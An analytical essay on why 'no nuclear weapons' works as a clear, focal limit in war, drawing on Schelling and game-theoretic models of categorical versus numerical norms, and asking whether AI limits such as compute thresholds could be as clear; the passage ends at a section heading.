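# What made nuclear use a clear line, and whether lines in AI can be as clear

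## Focal points and why limits in war need them

The nuclear threshold is the line between fighting without nuclear weapons and using any at all. The United States crossed it in August 1945, when it bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and no state has crossed it in war since. One explanation is that "no nuclear weapons" is an unusually clear place for enemies to stop, because each side knows where the line is and can expect the other to know it too. This explanation also matters for artificial intelligence, where people now propose limits such as a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train a model. If clarity helped the nuclear threshold hold, the prospects of an AI limit depend partly on whether it can be clear in the same way.

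The threshold has held through wars that tested it. *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Thomas Schelling's Nobel lecture (2005), reviews wars that nuclear-armed states fought without using their nuclear weapons: the United States in Korea and Vietnam, Israel in 1973, Britain in the Falklands, and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. In each, the enemy had no nuclear weapons. Later crises have come closer to the line. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026) reports that in 2022 US agencies put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 50% if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. In 2025 India and Pakistan attacked each other with aircraft, missiles and drones on a scale not seen before between nuclear-armed states. In November 2026, amid unsupported claims that the United States was about to strike an underground site in Iran with a nuclear weapon, Cook (2026), in *What a US nuclear strike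 on Iran's Pickaxe Mountain could look like*, judged such a strike very unlikely and noted that it would be the first nuclear use since 1945.

The idea that a limit can hold because it stands out also comes from Schelling, who worked it out in the 1950s. His argument begins outside war, with people trying to find each other.

### Meeting without talking

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, set his readers this problem. You and another person have each been told to meet the other in New York City, but not where. You have no earlier understanding about where to meet, and you cannot communicate. Where do you go?

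A place is right only if the other person goes there too. Even so, more than half of the people Schelling asked chose Grand Central Station. When he gave them the date of the meeting but not the hour, nearly all of them picked noon. His sample was small and, by his own account, unscientific. He had found his respondents in New Haven, Connecticut, whose trains run into Grand Central, and he thought this might have influenced their choice of station.

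Grand Central at noon is a focal point, an option that stands out, so people trying to coordinate without talking all expect one another to choose it. Schelling's other example is a husband and wife who lose each other in a department store. He can't work out where she will go, because she will go where she thinks he will look, and that depends on where she thinks he expects her to be. They could reason this way forever without settling on a place, so they have to rely on some conspicuous feature of the store.

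A conspicuous feature works less well as a focal point when there are several of it. Schelling gave people maps and asked them to pick a meeting place. On a map with one house and many crossroads, eleven people chose the house and so met, while the four who chose a crossroads went to four different ones. On a map with many houses and one crossroads, most people chose the crossroads. Focal points also depend on the people choosing. Ordinary people lost on a circular plain might head for its centre, but on an irregular plain only those who know some mathematics would think of meeting at the centre of gravity. Similarly, a limit that seems obvious to one government may not seem obvious to another.

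### Common knowledge

A meeting place works only if each person expects the other to choose it and thinks the other expects the same of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) distinguishes mutual knowledge from common knowledge. If every student in a class knows that the instructor will be late, but each thinks that nobody else knows, the fact is mutual knowledge. If one student then says it aloud to the class, it becomes common knowledge, because everyone now knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on without end.

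The difference can change what people do, even when the announcement contains no news. Suppose two diners both have barbecue sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not their own, so each already knows that at least one face is messy. The cook now announces that at least one face is messy, and rings a bell repeatedly until anyone with a messy face has wiped it. At the first ring neither moves. Each then reasons: "If my face were clean, the other diner would have seen no sauce on me, known that the messy face was theirs, and wiped it. They did nothing, so mine must be messy too." At the second ring both reach for a napkin. Both had already seen sauce, but the announcement let each know that the other also knew at least one face was messy.

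Such an announcement is a public signal, meaning evidence that all parties see and know the others see too. Its absence can matter a great deal in a war, because if two governments each learn privately that somebody has broken a limit, neither can be sure what the other knows or whether the other is waiting for a response. Common knowledge in the strict sense requires an endless chain in which each side knows that the other knows, and so on. People can coordinate without the full chain, and philosophers and game theorists have worked out weaker versions of it. Schelling used the term loosely when he called the inhibition on nuclear use "common knowledge". He meant that it was so confidently shared that the Soviet Union would not even have thought of using nuclear weapons in Afghanistan.

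### Tacit bargaining in war

Unlike the couple in the department store, enemies mostly want different things. But enemies in a limited war, in which both sides hold back some of their means, share an interest in keeping it limited. Negotiating the limits is hard because communication is poor, an offer to talk may look like weakness, and one side may even prefer to leave the limits vague so that the other stays afraid. Any shared limits therefore tend to come from tacit bargaining, that is, from actions and expectations rather than an explicit agreement.

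Schelling also tested this with a map. Two opposing commanders each want as much ground as possible without a battle. Each must order troops to take up a line without communicating with the other. If the lines overlap, the troops fight, and if they leave much empty ground in between, a clash follows anyway. Twenty-eight of the respondents drew their line exactly along the river on the map. The other fifteen drew fourteen different lines, and only one of the 56 possible pairings of opponents among them would have avoided a clash. Even a commander who got less land from the river boundary had no better line that the other could be counted on to guess.

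Some limits in real wars look similar. During the Korean War, the United States did not bomb airbases in China. Schelling recalled in the 2005 lecture that Chinese aircraft from Manchuria touched their wheels down at North Korean airstrips on the way to American targets. This maintained the rule that bombing sorties came from North Korea. The rule had force only because both sides acted on it.

His other main case is poison gas in the Second World War. The belligerents had some earlier understandings to draw on, but their restraint was largely tacit. They could in principle have settled on a narrower limit than total abstention, such as allowing gas only against soldiers, only by the defending side, or only after a warning. Some of these rules might have made sense, and some might have been more even-handed. But neither side could tell which of them the other had in mind, whereas "no gas"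 was unambiguous.

Schelling's theory is about which limits enemies are likely to find, if they find any. He was explicit that it gave no new sense of how likely they are to succeed. He thought the facts that the Korean War had stayed limited and that gas had gone unused were better evidence on that point than anything in his theory.

Unwritten limits have also become more prominent as written ones have lapsed. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on February 5, 2026. Woolf (2026), in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*, argues that without such treaties, informal norms will have to do more to manage the competition. New START restricted how many weapons the two countries could deploy, but the nuclear threshold never depended on it. Woolf traces the norm of non-use to the 1950s and 1960s, when atmospheric tests and memories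 of Hiroshima kept leaders and the public aware that these weapons were different.

### The written-limits exercise

In an appendix to the 1960 book, Schelling turned the meeting problem into a test for limits on nuclear weapons. Several people, working separately and with no prior arrangement, each write down a proposed limit on nuclear use. They all get a prize if their limits match, and nothing otherwise.

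The players may write any limits, in as much detail as they like. They can restrict the size of the weapons, who may use them and how often. They can permit tactical but not strategic use, or defensive but not offensive use. They can spare cities or require a warning. They can also write "no limits at all" or "no atomic weapons at all". The only aim is to match, so a wise or humane limit doesn't help a player if nobody else wrote it.

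Schelling predicted that the people who matched would be those who chose simple, discrete, qualitative limits, and that the others would find few partners or none. Suppose a player instead writes that each side may use weapons of up to one kiloton (an explosion with the energy of a thousand tons of TNT) against ships at sea. To match, every other player has to think of limiting both size and targets, and then choose the same targets and the same number, though two or five kilotons would be just as reasonable as one. Players who write "no atomic weapons" don't have to choose a number or a set of targets.

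Simplicity alone cannot explain how players in the exercise would choose between "no atomic weapons" and "no limits at all", because the two are equally simple. The most likely explanation is the history of non-use, which by 1960 had lasted fifteen years. That would fit Schelling's wider view that the distinction between nuclear and other weapons rested more on tradition and shared expectation than on physics. The result might then depend on when people played, since a group in late 1945 would have had the recent use of atomic weapons as its precedent.

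In Schelling's view, the exercise gives words like "simple" and "discrete" an objective meaning, because one can count how many people converge on a given limit. He reported no trial of it, and he did not claim that it proves which limits are stable. The players have a single shared interest, and the game ends once their papers match, whereas a limit in war has to last through moments when one side would gain by breaking it. Schelling gave a separate reason why a limit might last, which is that each side may doubt that the two could find another in time if this one were broken. Fear of ending up with no limit can lead a government to accept a local defeat rather than break the existing one. The strength of that fear varies from war to war, and an exercise of this kind cannot measure it.

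### Four features, and three kinds of AI line

Four features of nuclear use could help make abstention a focal point. First, a nuclear weapon either explodes or does not, so the two sides need not agree on how much is too much. Second, if use is observable, a state could not cross the line in secret, and its rivals would not have to take its word. Third, if the effects are also unmistakable, an explosion could serve as a public signal that leaves little room for dispute about what happened. Fourth, only a few states can cause a nuclear explosion, so fewer parties' expectations have to converge. Cook puts the number of states believed to have nuclear warheads at nine, and in the United States only the president can authorise their use.

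An AI line is any proposed limit on developing, releasing or using AI that its proposers want nobody to cross. These activities are rather different, so a comparison with nuclear use needs to specify which of them the line would forbid.

A limit on development applies to building a system, before anyone outside the developer has used it. One example is a compute threshold, a rule that no one may train a model with more than a fixed amount of computation.

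A limit on release lets developers build a system but restricts who can get it. A government might bar companies from publishing the weights of any model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model. This rule would depend on a capability threshold, a cutoff on what a model can do, as judged by tests or experts.

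A limit on use concerns what people do with a system that already exists. One example is a rule that states must leave any decision to fire a nuclear weapon to a human, not an AI system. Human control is the theme of the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). A company could break the first of these three rules inside its own data centre and the second by posting a file online. A government would break the third through the way it sets up its chain of command.

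## Why a limit set by degree tends to unravel

Schelling wrote that limits in war have to be "qualitative and discrete, rather than quantitative and continuous". By 1960 atomic weapons came in a nearly continuous range of sizes, so no size was a more obvious place to stop than the next one up.

He wanted a limit to be easy to check, and he also wanted any breach to be an open and dramatic act, after which both sides risk finding no other limit to stop at. The Soviet border was one of his examples. The land a hundred miles north of the border with Iran differed little from the land a hundred miles south, but if Western troops crossed it, neither side could point to an obvious place further in where they would halt. A Soviet government that let a small incursion pass would therefore have accepted that its territory was open to a gradually expanding war. Breaking one rule also weakens the remaining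 rules, because it shows that neither side can take their authority for granted.

A small breach of a limit on size is much less dramatic. If two enemies have tacitly agreed to use no weapon larger than one kiloton and one of them uses a 1.1-kiloton weapon, the other has little reason to treat this as the end of all restraint. It would have only slightly more reason if the weapon were 1.2 kilotons.

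If governments can meet and write a number down, they no longer have to guess it, which removes part of the difficulty. But Hoffman, Yoeli and colleagues argue in *Why norms are categorical* (2018) that even a number everybody knows will usually fail if several parties have to enforce it together. Most of the same researchers later reworked the proofs and added experiments in *The Emergence of Categorical Norms* (Yoeli, Dalkiran and colleagues).

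### The punishment game

The model covers two kinds of rule. A cutoff marks one point on a continuous scale, as in "no government may kill more than 1% of its civilians". A categorical limit bans a kind of act, whatever its size, as in "no government may use chemical weapons".

Two witnesses, say France and the United States, each receive some evidence about a possible violation. Without comparing evidence, they decide at the same moment whether to punish it, for example with sanctions. Each wants to punish if the other does, but not alone. The table gives one witness's payoffs, using the numbers from Hoffman and colleagues' example.

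| | The other punishes | The other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| This witness punishes | a = 4 | b = 0 |
| This witness holds back | c = 2 | d = 4 |

The model requires only that a is greater than c and d is greater than b, so that each witness does best by matching the other. Suppose a witness thinks the other will punish with probability r. On average, punishing then pays ra + (1 − r)b and holding back pays rc + (1 − r)d. Punishing pays more when r is greater than

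p = (d − b) / (a − c + d − b).

p is how confident a witness must be that the other will punish before punishing is worthwhile. It rises with d − b, the loss from punishing alone. In the example, p is 4/6, or about 0.67.

### How a cutoff slips

Suppose the two governments have agreed to punish any regime that kills more than 1,000 civilians. Each government's estimate may be off by up to 100 in either direction, and beforehand neither has reason to think any one death toll more likely than another. If the American estimate is just above 1,000, the true figure could be anywhere from about 900 to 1,100, and the French estimate is about as likely to be below the cutoff as above it.

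The United States therefore thinks there is a 50% chance that France will punish. Its expected payoff is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2 from punishing and 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 from holding back. So it holds back, even though its own evidence indicates that the regime has crossed the line.

This temptation affects only estimates close to the cutoff. With an estimate of 1,150, the United States would be about 97% sure that the French figure was also above 1,000. By this report's calculation from the model's formulas, it would reach the 67% confidence it needs at an estimate of about 1,037. If this were the only problem, the rule would still work with a slightly higher number.

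But France can work this out too. If the United States will punish only above 1,037, a French government with an estimate of 1,037 faces the same even odds that the Americans faced at 1,000, so France waits for about 1,073. The United States anticipates this and waits for 1,110. After ten steps the working cutoff is about 1,367, and it keeps climbing until no death toll on the scale would lead either government to punish.

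Better intelligence slows the climb but doesn't stop it. If estimates were wrong by at most 10 deaths, each step would be about 4 deaths instead of 37, but the steps would continue as long as any error remained.

The cutoff can also slide downward. When p is below 0.5, a witness loses more by standing aside while the other punishes than by punishing alone. It therefore punishes at estimates slightly below the cutoff, and the cutoff falls until the witnesses punish everything. The cutoff is stable only if p is exactly 0.5, which would be a coincidence.

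The rule can fail even if governments don't reason through all these steps. Hoffman and colleagues also simulated a population whose members all began by punishing above the same low cutoff. In each round, strategies that had earned more became more common, and a few members tried new cutoffs at random. With p above 0.5, the average cutoff rose until nobody punished, and the average of 500 runs showed the same pattern.

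Adding more witnesses doesn't make the cutoff hold either. In the model, if one of ten witnesses has an estimate exactly on the line, that witness should think it equally likely that any number of the others, from zero to nine, will punish. The cutoff holds only if the payoffs happen to balance across all those possibilities.

### When the limit turns on kind

With a categorical limit, a witness either sees a violation or doesn't, and no evidence is borderline. In the worked example, 20% of the cases the witnesses judge are real violations (q = 0.2). Each witness is wrong 5% of the time, either missing a real violation or seeing one that never happened.

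Out of 10,000 such cases, 2,000 are real violations. The United States detects 1,900 of these and raises 400 false alarms among the other 8,000, so it sees a violation 2,300 times. France also sees one in 1,825 of those 2,300 cases, or 79%. That is above the 67% the United States needs, so it punishes, and France does too by the same reasoning. A country that sees nothing puts the chance that the other saw a violation at only 6%, so it holds back. The rule holds because neither country gains by departing from it.

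But the rule depends on those two rates. The first row below is the published example. I calculated the other rows using a formula from Yoeli and colleagues.

| Share of cases that are real violations | Error rate of each witness | Chance that the other saw it too | Does the rule hold at p = 0.67? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 79% | Yes |
| 20% | 20% | 50% | No |
| 2% | 5% | 30% | No |
| 2% | 0.5% | 80% | Yes |

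Even a categorical limit can fail if violations are hard to see or rare. When violations are rare, false alarms can outnumber real detections. If only 200 of the 10,000 cases are real violations, the United States detects 190 of them but also raises 490 false alarms. Most of its sightings are therefore mistakes, and France, whose errors are independent, usually sees nothing when the United States reports a violation.

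The model uses a single error rate for misses and false alarms, but false alarms do much more damage when violations are rare. If real violations stay at 2% of cases and each witness still misses 5% of them, cutting false alarms to one in a thousand raises the chance that the second witness sees a violation when the first does from 30% to 90%. If instead the witnesses never miss a violation but still raise false alarms 5% of the time, that chance rises only to about 33% (the 90% and 33% figures are again the present author's). A limit that governments rarely break therefore needs evidence that produces very few false alarms, and the unmistakable effects of a nuclear explosion might provide it.

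Many scales fall between a yes-or-no question and a continuum. Hoffman and colleagues analyzed the case where harm comes in separate levels. With ten levels and estimates that are off by at most one level, a cutoff can hold for any p between 0.33 and 0.67. With a hundred levels and estimates off by up to ten, it can hold only if p is between about 0.48 and 0.52. The finer the levels are compared with the errors, the more the scale behaves like a continuous one.

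Hou (2026), in *Coordination on a Grid*, finds a similar pattern in a game where the reward for acting also depends on the underlying facts. When reports come in coarse categories, two people often receive identical reports, so a range of cutoffs can hold. Finer categories shrink this range. More accurate measurement on the same coarse scale can widen it, because two people's readings are more likely to fall in the same category.

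Replacing exact figures with a few broad grades would help negotiators only if the witnesses had no information beyond the grades. Hoffman and colleagues point out that witnesses can't save a cutoff by agreeing to ignore how close their estimates are to it. Each witness still knows its own estimate and gains by acting on it when it is near the cutoff.

### When a cutoff can hold

Many numerical limits do work, and the model allows for them. The simplest case is a limit based on a public signal. For example, Harvard students could have a norm of wearing flip-flops only when the large digital thermometer over Harvard Square reads 95 degrees or more. The thermometer may be wrong, but every student sees the same reading and knows that the others see it.

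Enforcers can also pool their evidence. France and the United States could enforce a limit on civilian deaths if they could commit to meeting at the United Nations and reviewing all their estimates together. Such a commitment is hard to make because a government whose interests differ from its partner's may prefer to withhold some evidence. Enforcers of a cutoff on AI training would have the same problem agreeing on a measurement.

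Advance commitment also keeps a limit set by degree from unraveling. A government that has bound itself to punish above 1,000 deaths can't change its mind at 1,010. An enforcer who can act alone also keeps the limit in place. The US Environmental Protection Agency sues companies whose emissions push pollution above a set level, without having to guess whether anyone else will sue too.

The basic model also assumes that the payoffs don't change with the size of the violation, but real governments presumably have more to gain from stopping a massacre than from punishing a single killing. If the gain from punishing rises steeply enough with the harm, a cutoff can survive, but only at the level of harm where a witness would lose as much by punishing alone as by standing aside while the other punished. The governments' payoffs determine that level, which may be far from the one negotiators would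 choose or the one that would prevent the most harm.

### Do people punish by kind?

Hoffman and colleagues apply the model to Syria. When President Obama considered military action over Bashar al-Assad's chemical weapons, critics asked why he had done so little about roughly 100,000 civilian deaths by other means. They answer that governments can sustain a norm against chemical weapons more easily than one against killing too many civilians. But a norm against chemical weapons is a poor guide to how much people suffer, and it can even forbid the less harmful option. Roosevelt's military advisers, for example, argued that gas would be more effective or more humane than conventional weapons on Iwo Jima.

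A simpler explanation is that differences in kind are easier to notice, describe and remember. The researchers accept that this plays some part, but doubt that it is enough when the stakes are high and leaders have time to deliberate, as on Iwo Jima and in Syria. Neither case can separate the two explanations, because chemical weapons are both a distinct category and easy to describe.

Yoeli and colleagues looked for the pattern in ordinary moral judgement. They gave 501 people in the United States and Canada short stories in which the size of a transgression varied. In one, state police execute between one and ten peaceful protest leaders, while a comparison group read only of rumours that proved false. A single execution raised the score for moral wrongness by 1.38, and further deaths made practically no difference. The pattern was weaker in a story about a country that attacks an island.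 The attack itself raised support for defending the island by 1.06, and each extra thousand inhabitants added 0.04. Across the story's range of one to ten thousand inhabitants, that adds up to about a third of the effect of the attack.

Each respondent saw only one version of a story, so someone who read about four executions couldn't compare it with a version that had one or nine. This may explain some of the indifference to numbers.

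A second experiment, with 578 people, used small amounts of money. A player chose between a fair die and one that made a partner much more likely to lose 25 or 50 cents. Some participants could pay to reduce this player's bonus. Others took the partner's place and could pay to leave the game. Among those facing the unfair die, doubling the possible loss had a bigger effect on what people would pay to leave than on what they would pay to punish. This fits the prediction that people attend to degree when they protect themselves and to kind when they punish. But the punishers acted alone, so the model's reason for ignoring degree, the need to coordinate with others, didn't apply. At most, they were following a habit from situations where punishment requires coordination.

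### Shared errors and moving in turn

The proofs assume that the witnesses' errors are independent, meaning that an American mistake about the death toll doesn't make a French mistake more likely. But real governments read the same news and often share intelligence, so many of their mistakes will coincide.

This helps a cutoff less than one might expect. Each estimate's error has a part that both governments share and a part that is private. The shared part moves both estimates together, so it gives neither government a reason to doubt the other. But because of the private part, a government whose estimate is right at the cutoff still has to treat the other's estimate as equally likely to fall on either side, so the cutoff still slips, in smaller steps. It stops slipping only when the private part disappears and both governments are in effect using the same measurement.

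Shared errors help a categorical limit much more. In the failing case above, 2% of cases are real violations, the error rate is 5%, and a government that sees an apparent violation is only 30% sure that the other government saw one too. If both governments relied on the same report a little more than half the time, that confidence would rise above 67% and the rule would hold (present author's calculation). But when they shared a false report, they would punish an innocent party together.

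People may also coordinate under weaker conditions than the proofs require. In *The power of sunspots*, Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer (2019) had participants play a coordination game while receiving random signals that had no bearing on the payoffs. Participants came to follow signals that everyone could see. They sometimes also followed highly correlated private signals, even where theory says this is not an equilibrium because someone would gain by doing otherwise. Signals affected behaviour more when they were more closely correlated. Governments with nearly identical estimates might likewise keep to a cutoff for longer than the model allows. This evidence is indirect, since the signals carried no information about a violation and participants were not deciding whether to punish one.

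The assumption that both witnesses choose at the same moment matters more. Suppose the United States moves first and France watches. If the United States punishes, France gets 4 by joining in and 2 by standing aside. If the United States holds back, France gets 0 by punishing alone and 4 by also holding back. France therefore does best by copying the American decision, whatever its own estimate. The United States no longer has to guess what France will do, and in this example it gets 4 either way, so it has no reason to depart from the agreed cutoff. If it also slightly preferred to punish serious violations and ignore trivial ones, it would choose to keep to a cutoff, though perhaps its own rather than the agreed one.

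A coalition with an accepted leader could therefore enforce a numerical limit that the same governments could not enforce as equals. This works if the followers learn of the leader's decision in time and care only about acting together. If a French government would refuse to join sanctions that its own evidence didn't support, the United States would again have to guess whether France would join.

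The model also fits some of Schelling's cases better than others. It describes outsiders who must act together against a violator, such as allies deciding on sanctions. In a war between two states, the victim of a breach can retaliate alone, much as the Environmental Protection Agency can sue. Schelling's problem still threatens a cutoff there, because each small step past the number seems too minor to justify a drastic response and no later number is a more obvious place to stop.

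## Whether a nuclear explosion differs in kind from other explosions

A rule of "no nuclear weapons" avoids the problems of a cutoff only if nuclear weapons form a category of their own. People who say they do often conflate the claim that nuclear weapons are bigger than other weapons with the claim that they are different in kind, so that even a tiny one counts. Size alone would not support a limit on all nuclear weapons, because a government could argue that its smallest warhead belonged with ordinary bombs.

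### How the explosions work, and how large they are

A conventional explosive such as TNT releases energy by rearranging atoms into new molecules, which leaves their nuclei unchanged. A nuclear weapon gets its energy from the nuclei. In fission, a neutron splits a heavy nucleus, usually of uranium-235 or plutonium-239. The split releases energy and two or three neutrons, which can split other nuclei, so the reaction grows very quickly until the material blows itself apart. In fusion, light nuclei (forms of hydrogen) join into heavier ones. This takes such high temperatures that weapons use a fission explosion to start it.

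Splitting every nucleus in a kilogram of plutonium would release about as much energy as 17,000 tons of TNT. A nuclear explosion also has effects that a chemical one doesn't. *General Principles of Nuclear Explosions*, a chapter of Glasstone and Dolan's 1977 handbook on nuclear weapons, describes a burst of penetrating radiation at the moment of the explosion, a radioactive residue that keeps emitting similar radiation, and heat radiation that can burn skin and start fires at considerable distances.

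The chapter also counts "tremendously greater power" among the differences, but this does not hold for every nuclear weapon. In the early 1960s American soldiers had the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon they could fire from a recoilless rifle at targets one or two miles away. Its 51-pound warhead was the smallest and lightest fission weapon the United States deployed, according to the Nevada National Security Site (2023). In July 1962 testers set off one of these warheads about three feet above the Nevada desert. It exploded with the energy of 22 tons of TNT, according to Brookings' *The Davy Crockett*. The largest conventional bomb in the American arsenal, the MOAB, explodes with the energy of about 11 tons of TNT, a figure that the nuclear history blog Restricted Data (2012) takes from Wikipedia.

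The table adds some larger explosions. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin, 2025) gives the figures for the B61-12, a modern American bomb with four selectable yields, and for the Minuteman III missile.

| Explosion | Source of energy | Yield in tons of TNT |
|---|---|---|
| MOAB | Chemical | 11 |
| Davy Crockett warhead, 1962 test | Nuclear | 22 |
| Russian conventional bomb, 2007 (Russia's claim) | Chemical | 44 |
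| B61-12, lowest setting | Nuclear | 300 |
| Munitions ship in Halifax harbour, 1917 | Chemical | about 2,900 |
| Minor Scale, US military test, 1985 | Chemical | about 4,000 |
| Hiroshima, 1945 | Nuclear | about 15,000 |
| B61-12, highest setting | Nuclear | 50,000 |
| Minuteman III warhead | Nuclear | 300,000 |
| Largest Soviet test, 1961 | Nuclear | about 50,000,000 |

For explosions in general, nuclear and non-nuclear yields overlap a lot. The ship that blew up in Halifax, Canada, released about ten times as much energy as a B61-12 on its lowest setting. In the Minor Scale test, the US military detonated a huge stack of ammonium nitrate and fuel oil in New Mexico to imitate the blast of a small nuclear weapon.

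The yields of nuclear and conventional weapons that an army can deliver barely overlap. Schelling said in his Nobel lecture that by the end of the Eisenhower administration nuclear weapons could have smaller yields than the largest conventional explosives. But the Davy Crockett test was twice as powerful as the MOAB. One conventional bomb in the table exceeds that test, and Russia is the only source for its yield. The MOAB and the Davy Crockett differ much more in weight than in yield. The MOAB weighs almost ten tons and releases roughly the energy of its own weight in TNT, while the Davy Crockett warhead released the energy of about 900 times its weight in TNT.

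### Schelling's argument for the line

In an appendix to his 1960 book, Schelling accepted that small weapons had removed most of the technical reason for treating nuclear weapons as special in a limited war. Ground troops could now use them with modest equipment, and navies and air forces were getting nuclear depth charges and air-to-air rockets. Some people concluded that an accurate, low-yield nuclear weapon was just another form of artillery, and that using it need not disturb the other limits on a war. In 1955, President Eisenhower had said he saw no reason not to use such weapons on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else".

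This conclusion assumes, though its supporters tended not to say so, that only a difference in the weapons' effects could matter for limiting a war. Schelling rejected this assumption. He pointed out that Russian soldiers differ from Chinese soldiers no more than nuclear weapons differ from other weapons, yet the nationality of the troops had repeatedly affected whether a war stayed limited. No law forced governments to respond to a new nationality or a crossed border. They responded because of what they would seem to be accepting if they didn't.

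In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling goes through the choices available once somebody has used a nuclear weapon (passages reprinted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, 2026). If ten nuclear weapons are acceptable, he asks, why not eleven, or a hundred? If a government may use one only on troops in the field, how close to a village may it fall? If the two sides allow a single exception for a uniquely important bridge, there will be a second target almost as important as the bridge, and a third almost as important as the second.

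Small warheads weakened the physical case for separating nuclear weapons from other weapons. They also made it harder to limit nuclear weapons by size, because they filled the gaps where a limit might have settled.

Strategists did try to draw a line between "tactical" and "strategic" nuclear weapons. *It's better to forget physics* (Ruhl 2020) describes how a group of American defence intellectuals in the early Cold War promoted the distinction as crucial to survival while openly calling it "arbitrary" and "illogical". The distinction has never become precise. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *What are Tactical Nuclear Weapons?* notes that the term has no universal definition and that many Russian and American tactical weapons are far more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb. It also quotes James Mattis, then US defense secretary, who said in 2018 that he didn't think there was any such thing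 as a tactical nuclear weapon.

That leaves two options that stand out, using no nuclear weapons or using them without limit. Schelling argued that the first restrains both sides because each believes the other recognises it. He wrote that "the authority is in the expectations themselves", and not in what they are attached to. He gave the example of bows and arrows, which also kill and maim. Nobody proposes banning them on the grounds that apply to nuclear weapons, because people expect soldiers to use them whenever it is expedient.

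Statements by two American officials in the 1950s support this part of the argument. Both men expected other people to treat atomic weapons as different, whether or not they themselves believed in a physical difference. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, told the National Security Council in 1953 that the United States should break down the "false distinction" between atomic and other weapons. He saw no good basis for the distinction, but he evidently thought it was restraining his government. During the Korean War another official, whom Goddard and Larkin quote, observed that atomic bombing might achieve the same military results as conventional bombing and still have a "vastly different" effect on world opinion.

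If the line rests on expectations, governments can also strengthen or weaken it without changing their weapons. Schelling suggested that a government that wanted to be free to use nuclear weapons could use nuclear explosives widely for digging and earth-moving in poor countries, or train friendly troops there with real nuclear explosions. To keep the line, a government could negotiate a ban on tests, and even long discussions about a ban would help. He also expected one use in war to do lasting damage, since neither side could rely on a tradition of non-use in the next war after breaking it in this one. By 2005 he was less sure, because a second use might have renewed the horror of Hiroshima or might have shown that nuclear weapons were effective and usable.

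### What physics contributes

The physics still matters in Schelling's argument. He says expectations usually need some distinctive feature to converge on. The source of a weapon's energy is an unusually good one because no arsenal contains weapons that are half nuclear. The Davy Crockett shows how wide the gap between nuclear and conventional weapons is. Even if its 51-pound warhead had been entirely ordinary high explosive, that explosive would have supplied only about a thousandth of the 22-ton yield. If engineers had built a range of weapons that drew 10%, 40% or 70% of their energy from fission, people would have had to choose a cutoff for what counted as "nuclear".

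Conventional explosives have no comparable break. In Isegoria's extracts, Schelling points out that nobody would expect two enemies to observe a weight limit on TNT bombs, whether one ton, ten or fifty. He asks why a one-kiloton nuclear bomb should be so different from a kiloton of high explosive dropped in a single attack, and answers only that it is, and that "everybody knows the difference".

But a plain physical difference is not enough to produce a limit. Napalm burns its victims where a shell tears them apart, an obvious difference, yet the United States dropped napalm throughout the Korean War. The physics explains why the nuclear category is easy to name and hard to stretch, but not why governments chose to stop there. Explaining that choice requires the memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and the years of non-use that followed. President Johnson made this connection in 1964, when he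 said that after "19 peril-filled years" without nuclear use, breaking the record would be "a political decision of the highest order". An AI line could acquire such a history only with time, and it would need a category with few doubtful members from the start.

### Nuclear explosions that seem less objectionable

Several proposals have tested whether people object to nuclear explosions as such or only to their usual effects. The neutron bomb is a small nuclear weapon that kills mainly by radiation, at distances where its blast and heat are comparatively mild. When the Carter administration considered producing it in the 1970s, opponents used an argument that, according to Schelling, critics had worked out some fifteen years earlier. Nobody doubted that using the bomb would cross the nuclear line, but opponents worried that because it did less damage to buildings, leaders would be tempted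 to use it where they would never use another nuclear weapon, and that larger weapons would then follow by steps.

Accurate low-yield weapons now raise the same worry. Goddard and Larkin cite an estimate that an American strike on China's missile silos with Minuteman missiles would kill three to four million people, and that accurate low-yield weapons might reduce the deaths to as few as 700. Such weapons weaken the reason for abstaining if governments abstain mainly to spare civilians, but not if they abstain because the weapons are nuclear. Goddard and Larkin add that people can argue about which distinction matters. Supporters of the new weapons could persuade others that the important moral distinction is between precise and imprecise weapons. It would then be as clear as ever which weapons are nuclear, but that would no longer determine which weapons are acceptable to use.

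A peaceful nuclear explosion is the same physical event as the explosion of a nuclear weapon, but with a different purpose. Engineers proposed using such explosions to dig harbours, cut new river beds in northern Russia and build a bypass canal for the Nile. These projects would not have crossed the nuclear threshold, which concerns use in war. According to Schelling, the decisive argument against them was that they would accustom the world to nuclear explosions and so weaken the inhibition on using nuclear weapons.

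The United States carried out 27 peaceful nuclear explosions and the Soviet Union more than a hundred, and neither country went on to use nuclear weapons in war. This is some evidence that the tradition was sturdier than the critics feared, but it is not very strong, since most of the explosions took place underground in remote parts of the two countries' own territory, where few people saw them. Large, visible projects in dozens of countries might have weakened the tradition more.

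A proposal from the 1970s called for setting off small thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns and using the heat to make steam for electricity. There would have been no enemy and no victims, and Schelling describes the energy as ecologically clean. He recalled that American arms controllers and energy analysts rejected the idea unanimously and without argument, as if the objections were too obvious to state. This is one man's recollection of a fairly small professional circle, but it is hard to explain the reaction by any harm the explosions would have done.

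A detonation at high altitude is closer to warfare. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon about 250 miles above the Pacific. It killed nobody, but the electromagnetic pulse put out some streetlights in Hawaii, about 900 miles away, and the radiation damaged satellites. A government at war might do something similar to disable an enemy's electronics, and then insist that it had hurt no one. That defense might hold under a limit on killing civilians, but the detonation would still break a rule of "no nuclear weapons".

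It is uncertain whether other governments would apply the rule so strictly. The closest evidence in Goddard and Larkin is a survey of Russian citizens by Smetana and Onderco, whose respondents would not support even a demonstration explosion in an unpopulated area. That fits a rule about the kind of weapon. However, the respondents were ordinary citizens judging a possible use by their own side. A leader under attack has to decide how severely to answer an explosion that has already happened, and might well answer a demonstration less severely than the destruction of a city.

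### Where the word "nuclear" is itself in doubt

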